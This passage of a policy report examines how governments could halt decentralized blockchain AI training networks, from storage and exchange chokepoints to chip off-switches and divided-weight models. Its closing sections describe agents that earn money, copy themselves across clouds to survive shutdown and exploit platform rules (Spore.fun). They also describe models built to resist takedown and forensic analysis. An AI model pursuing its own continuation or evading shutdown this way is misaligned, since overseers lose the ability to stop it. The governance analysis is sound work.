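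- China's miners could ship their machines abroad fairly freely. Advanced AI chips are scarcer and more expensive, and moving them across some borders requires a license.

An AI network would also need people to replace the lost machines while companies are competing for the same chips. A ban in one large country could therefore do more lasting damage to AI training than China's ban did to Bitcoin, although that depends on how many of the chips are there.

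### Storage, code hosts and websites

Participants also rely on companies that store files and publish software. Cloudflare stored the updates for Covenant-72B, GitHub hosts Bittensor's code, and Agora's contributors needed Hugging Face accounts. Each company can block an account within hours of receiving an order, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and a blocked customer can often find another supplier.

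A US court used companies like these against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service on the Ethereum blockchain. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. The service's founders handed control to the DAO in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO itself for running an illegal trading platform.

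In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the regulator by default because nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent injunction. The CFTC (2023) explained that the order also applied to any company that provided Ooki's web hosting or domain name. Gray, writing for the law firm Ifrah Law, reports that the court told those companies to shut down the website.

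A network can't escape a lawsuit just by having no company in charge. But closing a website doesn't remove a smart contract from a blockchain, and anyone with suitable software can still use the contract. Closing a website would disrupt inference more than training. An inference service such as Chutes needs a website or a marketplace where customers can find it, while participants in a training run connect through their own software and might hardly notice if the project's website disappeared.

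### Exchanges

Most miners pay their bills in ordinary money, so they need an exchange or another buyer to turn TAO into dollars. At about $50 an hour for eight GPUs, the participants in a run like Covenant-72B would together spend roughly $29,000 a day.

A government could order exchanges to stop trading TAO, Bittensor's token, and they could comply within a day. Training would slow over the following days or weeks as participants ran out of money. Those with savings, other income or faith in a recovery might stay, and exchanges in other countries might keep trading the token. Bittensor survived the sudden drop in TAO's price when Covenant AI left, so a fall would probably have to be much larger or last much longer to shut the network down.

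An order aimed at one dangerous model would also take money from people doing unrelated work, because Bittensor's 128 subnets all depend on TAO.

### Developers and the Tornado Cash case

The people behind these networks are often easy to find. The Covenant-72B paper lists nine authors, and Bittensor's co-founders give interviews. A government with legal grounds could order them to stop or prosecute them. It would have more trouble identifying large token holders, who may be known only by their wallet addresses.

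The best-known precedent is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace a payment. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Willett (2024) wrote that the sanctions law lets the government block "property", which must be something a person can own. In 2020 the developers and more than 1,100 volunteers had permanently removed everyone's power to change or delete at least 20 of the contracts. Nobody could exclude others from using these contracts, so the court concluded that nobody could own them. They had also kept working throughout the sanctions. Willett distinguished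 them from contracts that someone can still change, because developers could disconnect those if they chose to comply.

Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the ruling didn't decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes the official explanation, which cited "novel legal and policy issues" raised by using financial sanctions against evolving technology.

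Legal action affected the developers of Tornado Cash more than the software. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. When OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, it kept the sanctions on a third developer, Roman Semenov.

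Even when governments can't switch off software, they can punish the people responsible for it. Prosecution may deter others from building something similar, but it takes years and doesn't stop programs that are already running.

#### Why AI networks have less protection

The appeals court's reasoning would give most AI networks little protection. Three keyholders can change Bittensor's rules, which makes it more like the contracts that Willett said developers could disconnect. Servers, storage accounts and tokens also clearly have owners. The ruling interprets only one law, from 1977, which Willett suggested Congress might update.

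Hardware is the more important difference between Tornado Cash and AI training. Tornado Cash's contracts are small programs that run on Ethereum's many existing computers, so they need no hardware of their own. Training needs expensive processors running for weeks, and each has an owner who can comply with a shutdown order. If Nous Research permanently gave up the power to change Psyche's coordinator contract on Solana, that contract might be as hard to stop as Tornado Cash's, but it would have nothing to coordinate without GPUs.

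### An order to stop a run like Covenant-72B

Suppose that halfway through a run built like Covenant-72B, a US court orders a halt, and the organizers and Bittensor's keyholders refuse to help. The run depends on these things:

| What the run needs | Who could cut it off | Effect on training | Could the run replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for updates | Cloudflare | Stops after the current round | Yes, but everyone would have to switch together |
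| The validator that chooses updates | Its operator or hosting company | Stops after the current round | Only if participants agreed to follow another one |
| Participants' servers | Owners and cloud companies | Slows as more of them leave | Yes, while pay attracts newcomers with suitable chips |
| Bittensor's blockchain | Whoever hosts the block producers | Little at first, then payments and new registrations stop | With difficulty |
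| A market for TAO | Exchanges | Slows over days or weeks | Partly, through other exchanges |
| Public copies of the code | GitHub or another host | Almost none, since participants already have the software | Easily |

Pressuring Cloudflare, an American company, would be the quickest way to stop the shared training. According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant uploaded updates to their own Cloudflare account and made its location visible to everyone on the network, so investigators could have listed the accounts by watching the run. If Cloudflare blocked them all, participants would finish their 20 minutes of training and find no updates to download. They could keep training their separate copies, but the shared model would stop improving.

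That halt might be brief, because other companies sell similar storage. Losing the validator would probably do more lasting damage, because participants would have to agree on a replacement. A run also needs people who can adjust it when problems arise, as Covenant-72B's organizers did twice.

Going after participants one by one would be much less effective. Covenant-72B had spare capacity, since a typical round had about 24 active participants but used updates from only about 17. Suppose an order removed half of the participants with 40 days of training left. If nobody replaced them and all the remaining updates were usable, about 12 participants would contribute to each round, and the run would need about 55 days instead of 40 to process the remaining text. Newcomers could shorten that, since the reward system was designed to keep more participants active than the run could use.

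The order would also have to come before the training ends. A run like this takes about 81 days without interruption, and an ordinary lawsuit would take much longer. The Ooki DAO case took more than eight months from complaint to judgment. Emergency orders can be much faster, as the one against Fable 5 was.

The best order would therefore go to Cloudflare and the validator's host at the same time, and then to the participants' cloud companies. It would halt the run but leave every participant with a full copy of the unfinished model. It would work only because of how Covenant AI designed the run. A true peer-to-peer network might have no storage company or validator, and a government would then have to target the processors themselves.

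### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want to build controls into the processors, so a government wouldn't need to find a cooperative company. Ansari's survey covers 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Seven monitor what people do with chips, six verify claims about their use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each as ready to use, achievable soon, in need of research, or speculative.

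The methods that are ready mostly rely on companies and inspectors. They include cloud billing records, visits to data centers and export controls. The ones that could reach a stranger's server directly are less mature:

- **Location checks:** A chip would exchange coded messages with servers in known places. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari considers a software version achievable soon and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run it for several years.
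- **Usage meters:** The chip would count its own arithmetic operations, so that inspectors could check how much computing a developer had used. This still needs research.
- **Off switches:** The chip would need a regularly renewed digital license. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits would each disable part of the chip if the license expired. This also needs research.

An off switch of this kind would matter more for a blockchain network than for a company, which a government can order to stop. But it would work only on new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

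These plans might come too late, because they work only while most advanced chips come from a few companies that governments can regulate. Ansari expects this to become less true by about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and 2036 in his optimistic one, as chipmaking spreads and training over slow connections improves. He warns that within a decade large training runs could become hard to detect physically, which would undermine most methods of control.

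Controls built into chips could also lead rival countries to make their own chips sooner. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says existing export controls have slowed China's AI industry, but warns that controls inside chips would give rival countries more reason to build their own. Once they had, the United States could no longer use chips as a tool of foreign policy. Ansari cites a mathematical model with a similar result, in which very strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country and very lenient ones lead to evasion.

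#### Limits on connections between chips

Another proposal would stop people from combining chips into large clusters. Chips could communicate at full speed within an approved group but at less than one gigabyte per second with chips outside it. Nobody makes chips with such a limit yet, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative.

Critics doubt that it would work for long. Ansari quotes a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who designed a plan for pausing AI development worldwide, that its usefulness is "increasingly questionable" because of progress in distributed training. They cite research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

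Covenant-72B supports the critics. Each participant probably needed about four gigabits (half a gigabyte) per second, which is below the proposed limit. Agora's minimum was a fortieth of the limit. The rule would therefore have slowed ordinary data centers but barely affected these networks. It might also have encouraged companies to improve the training methods these networks use. It could still make the largest runs less efficient, but Ansari found no study of what limit would stop them without also blocking legitimate scientific computing.

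#### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that AI is something computers, networks, data and software can do together, not a separate technology, and that it has grown along with them since the 1950s. To control what AI can do, a government would need power over all four, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing".

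Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, describes that system as globally integrated, so no country could govern it alone. He argues that attempts to do so would either fail or require extraordinary concentrations of power that might backfire on their supporters. He would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position and says supporters of controlling chips have to answer it. Blockchain networks make Mueller's argument more persuasive because they are meant to train AI on ordinary, widely owned computers. If they could do that at the scale of the leading companies, a government might have to monitor an enormous number of machines.

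For now, stopping a run like Covenant-72B would require the cooperation of one storage company and at most a few dozen server owners. Governments can also slow a network's growth even if they can't prevent every small run.

Mueller's alternative, rules for particular uses, works better against some dangers than others. Such rules could hold a hospital responsible for relying on a network's faulty medical model, wherever the model ran. They would do less against an anonymous criminal, and they offer no way to stop a model that is causing harm on its own.

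### Costs to lawful users and the risk of abuse

Outside intervention can hurt lawful users more than its targets. The people who sued over Tornado Cash had ordinary reasons to want privacy. One had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. The sanctions made such uses illegal for Americans, but as Willett noted, the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The users waited more than two years for the appeals court to rule in their favor.

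If a government froze Bittensor's blockchain to stop one subnet, it would also freeze everyone's TAO holdings. Blocking the storage accounts for a single training run would harm far fewer people and, at least for a run like Covenant-72B, would also be faster.

Monitoring has drawbacks even when nobody shuts anything down. It can expose trade secrets and private information, and Ansari reports concerns that officials could misuse a register of who owns AI chips. Large AI companies might also support strict rules to keep out academic researchers and smaller rivals.

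Stricter reporting rules would affect many people who have nothing to do with these networks. If the EU lowered its threshold far enough to include Covenant-72B, the rules would also cover K2, the data-center model of about the same size. Ansari cites a warning that lowering limits to catch small but dangerous systems would significantly disrupt legitimate academic and business work.

Off switches inside chips would carry the greatest risk of abuse. Whoever issued the licenses could disable computers in other countries during a trade dispute as easily as during an AI emergency. Most countries don't make advanced chips, and they would have good reason to refuse hardware that a foreign government could turn off. One proposed safeguard would require several governments to approve decisions jointly, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. The network builders object that a few people can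 cut off everyone else, and this objection would apply even more strongly to such a switch than to an AI company.

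## What stopping a network does to the models it has built

A court order that halted a run like Covenant-72B would keep the model from improving, but anyone with the weights could still use it. Covenant AI published them for anyone to download. Pluralis wants to train models that nobody holds in full, so that people can use them only through the network.

### When the weights are public

Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B, its chat version and unfinished copies saved during training under an Apache license. The license lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model, even commercially. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 144 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

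If Bittensor's blockchain stopped for good, nobody would earn TAO for improving the model, and any subnet that served it to customers would lose its subsidy. But everyone with a copy could keep running it, retrain it or pass it on.

Closing an inference subnet such as Chutes would affect existing models even less. Its customers would need another supplier, but the models it runs came from other companies and would still be available elsewhere.

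### A model that exists only in pieces

In Pluralis's Agora run, each contributor's machine held only one of the model's seven stages. Splitting a model this way doesn't prevent theft by itself, because a contributor could copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name to receive a different stage, and repeat this until they had all seven. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to make the collected stages useless.

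The method keeps changing neighboring pieces in ways that cancel out. For example, if one piece multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4, together they multiply by 12. The network might double the first number and halve the second, making them 6 and 2, then change them to 1.5 and 8 half a minute later. The current pieces always multiply by 12 together, but a thief who copied the first piece when it multiplied by 6 and the second when it multiplied by 8 would have a pair that multiplies by 48.

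In a real model, the pieces contain large tables of numbers (matrices) instead of single numbers. The network multiplies the last table in one piece, *V*, by a random matrix, *T*. It multiplies the first table in the next piece, *U*, by the inverse of that matrix:

(*V* × *T*) × (*T*⁻¹ × *U*) = *V* × *U*

The machines then discard *T*. A thief would have to reconstruct every random matrix the network used in between to combine pieces from different times.

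The machines on either side of a boundary see each *T* as they apply it. Someone who held neighboring pieces at two consecutive changes could match them up, so newcomers must wait for two changes before they receive a piece. The shortcuts that carry information past the layers of modern language models also help, because they tie each piece to the neighbors on both sides. An attacker would therefore need every stage within three consecutive changes, or about 90 seconds.

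Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success as:

chance ≈ (*N* − 2) × (3*pR*)ˢ

Here *N* is the number of changes the attacker stays for, *p* is the attacker's share of the machines, *R* is the number of copies of each stage, and *S* is the number of stages. For a model with 30 stages, 20 copies of each, and an attacker with 0.2% of the machines, the chance is far below one in a trillion even after a million changes, which would take almost a year. Without the method, an attacker who could switch stages every 30 seconds would almost certainly have all 30 within two hours.

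Small networks get much less protection. Long and colleagues want 3*pR* to stay below about 0.2. With 16 copies of each stage, roughly the number in most of Agora's stages, this holds only if an attacker controls less than 0.42% of the machines. Agora had only about 104 machines running at once, so one machine was more than twice that share. A network of this size would need other protections, such as never moving a machine to a different stage.

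#### What the tests found

Long and colleagues tried the method on two small published models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. The method worked at 32-bit precision, but at the 16-bit precision that people often use to run models, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. The remedy was to keep a more precise copy on disk, apply each change to that copy and reload it every time.

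Changing the pieces every 30 seconds made the Llama model run about 3% slower, increased the data sent between machines by 0.1%, and used about 10% more GPU memory. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the method increased training time by 1.6%, and the final loss was within 0.01 of that of ordinary training.

These drawbacks are small for the protection gained, but Long and colleagues measured them by simulating a network on a single machine. They didn't test the method among strangers on the internet, or against attackers who learn secrets from the timing of a computer's operations.

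Agora doesn't provide that test. Avraham and colleagues mention the method as an extension of their design but don't describe using it in the run. They also trained the model with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that doesn't work with the method. AdamW keeps a running average of squared corrections, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs the network would need to adjust that average after each change.

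Agora also had one participant, Pluralis, that could have put the whole model together. Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the stages in online storage, although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Contributors could not have done this, because the first and last stages ran only on Pluralis's machines.

#### Attacks that remain

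In the simplest remaining attack, a group of participants who together hold every stage at the same moment save their pieces and combine them. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no group controls more than a small share of the machines.

A thief with mismatched pieces could also retrain them until they fit together. At first the combined model did no better than random numbers. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 (lower is better) took about 60% of the computing that training from scratch would have taken, and reaching 17 took roughly 80%. In 2024 Long had set a stricter standard, under which stealing a usable model should cost more than training a new one.

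Whether 60% of the training cost is enough of a deterrent depends on the size of the model. For a run like Covenant-72B, which would have cost about $2.4 million at market prices, 60% is about $1.4 million. Many companies could afford that, though they might prefer to download a better model for free. If a model cost billions of dollars to train, only a government or a very large company could afford 60% of that.

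Another attack would cost almost nothing if it worked. Someone who saw how the same text looked as it crossed a boundary at two different times could calculate the missing matrices. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network sends text to machines at random. An attacker could try to get around that by sending identical false data both times. Long and colleagues suggest catching this by comparing each machine's output with that of others in the same stage, but they don't report testing this defense.

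Dividing the weights also doesn't stop people from imitating the model by training another one on its answers.

### How much of a network must disappear

A divided model can keep working as long as at least one copy of every stage remains. Agora had 8 machines in its first stage and about 16 in each of the other six. If a fraction *f* of the machines disappeared at random, the chance that every stage would survive is:

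(1 − *f*⁸) × (1 − *f*¹⁶)⁶

| Machines lost at random | Chance that every stage survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 84% | 51% |
| 90% | 17% |

Random losses would therefore have to reach about 84% before the model was as likely to stop as to continue. In a larger network, with 100 copies of each of seven stages, they would have to reach about 98%. In principle, seven machines, one for each stage, could keep the Agora model answering questions, though very slowly.

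Non-random losses could stop Agora much sooner. Removing the eight machines in the first stage, less than 8% of the total, would have been enough, and all eight belonged to Pluralis. If all 60 or so contributors had left instead, Pluralis's 44 machines would still have held the complete model. To stop a network without a central company this way, someone would have to know which machines ran the same stage. Agora's machines shared this information with one another, but Long and colleagues propose that the network hide it.

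Participants could restart a stopped model later if they had saved their pieces at the same moment. If they lost only one stage, they could keep the others and train a replacement, which might take much less computing than starting over. Pluralis saved a backup every 500 steps during the Agora run. Backups protect the model from accidents, but anyone who can read a whole backup has a full copy of the model, which the divided design is meant to prevent.

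### What a divided model means for safety

The two designs create nearly opposite problems:

| | Published weights, as with Covenant-72B | Divided weights, as Pluralis proposes |
|---|---|---|
| If the network stops | Existing copies keep working | The model stops and may be lost |
| Who can examine the weights | Anyone | Nobody, unless participants cooperate |
| Who can remove safeguards | Anyone with a copy | The owners together |
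| Who can correct a fault | Anyone, but only in new copies | The owners together, for every user |
| Who can withdraw the model | Nobody | Enough participants acting together |

A divided model has one clear safety advantage over published weights, which cannot be recalled. If the model proved dangerous and enough participants left, it could disappear completely, provided that nobody had kept a full set of pieces. That possibility also undermines the guaranteed access that supporters of these networks want.

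The divided design can also make faults easier or harder to fix. If Covenant-72B had a dangerous fault, Covenant AI could publish a corrected version without asking anyone, but people with the old version might never install it. On a divided network, the owners would have to agree on a correction, which would then reach every user because no old copies would be in circulation. If they couldn't agree, nobody could fix or withdraw the model.

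Outsiders would have trouble finding some faults in a divided model. They could ask it questions and judge its answers, but they couldn't study its weights for signs of hidden behavior or retrain a copy to see what it could do without its safeguards. Researchers can do both with published weights.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that participants with different interests monitor the model together, enforce rules for its use and publish measurements that outsiders can check. This could work if the monitors had the power to act on what they found. But the participants would be earning money from the model, and the paper doesn't explain who could overrule them.

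### AI agents that pay for their own computing

So far, people have decided whether to keep a model running. Some researchers are studying *AI agents* that might take over part of that decision by paying for their own computing. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as buying something or writing code. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that earns money online, spends it on computing and copies itself to other cloud services so that it can survive a shutdown.

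The paper calls such agents a near-term possibility but says that today's agents typically depend on computing and tools that a human operator provides.

The best-known experiment is probably Spore.fun, which *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes. Since 2024 it has run agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. They issue tokens to pay for their operation and create new agents as successors. A study of the project found that some agents survived in the market while others did not, that successors came to behave differently from one another, and that agents exploited the rules of the platforms they used. This shows that agents can raise money and spend it on staying online, but not that they could operate without the people who built the system or that customers would pay for their work once interest in new tokens faded.

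A wallet alone gives an agent little independence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An agent with a wallet can make payments without a person approving each one, but an administrator can still shut down the server it runs on. The agent also does not need cryptocurrency to make such payments. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists Stripe, Visa and Mastercard among the companies working to let agents pay through ordinary financial systems.

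How much control people keep depends on several things:

- **Keys:** Whoever has the keys to a wallet can spend or withhold its money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a typical arrangement in which the human owner keeps the owner keys, sets the agent's goal and collects the profit. But some processors have a sealed area where an agent can create keys that even its owner can't read.
- **Hosting:** Sealed hardware protects secrets, but it can't keep itself switched on. The owner of the machine can still unplug it, and a cloud company can close the account. An agent with copies on several services would be harder to stop.
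- **The model:** If an agent relies on a company's private model, that company can cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, it can switch to any other supplier.

The model may be the easiest of these for an agent to pay for. At the prices Chutes charged for DeepSeek's model in August, an agent that read 10 million word fragments and wrote 1 million each day would spend less than $6 a day, so even a small income would cover it. Earning that income reliably is harder, and an agent that depends on selling new tokens needs people to keep buying them.

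Blockchain AI networks could make such agents more durable by selling them computing power without identity checks. Payment would also give the networks' participants a reason to keep the agents running. This is a small version of the danger Long described, in which a valuable model attracts the computers it needs.

### Who tests the models and who answers for harm

A company can test a model before releasing it and delay the release if the results are bad. A network may have nobody responsible for this unless its organizers assign someone.

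The checks these networks already make, such as Gauntlet's scoring of updates and Agora's screening of newcomers, protect the training run. They don't test whether the finished model would give dangerous medical advice or help someone commit a crime.

The published results also focus on ability. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with other models on seven tests, none of which measures how a model responds to dangerous requests. Avraham and colleagues report no safety evaluation of the Agora model. They trained this small model on educational web pages to show that their system worked, so the omission probably matters little in practice, though it would matter more for a capable model that people relied on.

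A network could test a divided model for safety and refuse to offer it to the public until it passed. During the Agora run, a public website showed the model's scores on standard benchmarks as training progressed. On Bittensor, a subnet's owner could make safety part of the score that determines miners' pay. Someone would have to choose the tests, though, and miners would have an incentive to do well on those tests in particular.

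A model with published weights has to be tested before release. Covenant AI was the obvious choice to do this, since it organized the training run and chose what to publish. After release, people who run their own copies are better placed than Covenant AI to prevent harm, because they decide who uses the model and for what. The Apache license disclaims the developer's liability to users as far as the law allows, so someone harmed by a copy might have a better claim against the business that ran it.

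When a model is divided, one participant might supply the first few layers and another the next few, without either seeing a user's full exchange. Holding each of them responsible for every answer would be harsh, but excusing all of them could leave a victim with nobody to sue. If a company sells access to the model, it would be a more sensible target. Otherwise, a court might treat the owners as a group, as one did with Ooki DAO, but anonymous wallet holders might not pay the judgment.

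Self-funding agents could leave an even larger gap in accountability. The person who sets up an agent, gives it a goal and profits from it is the natural one to hold responsible for what it does. But the agent could keep running after its owner died or lost interest. If its keys were sealed in hardware, nobody could use its money to compensate a victim, and the company hosting it might be the only party still able to act.
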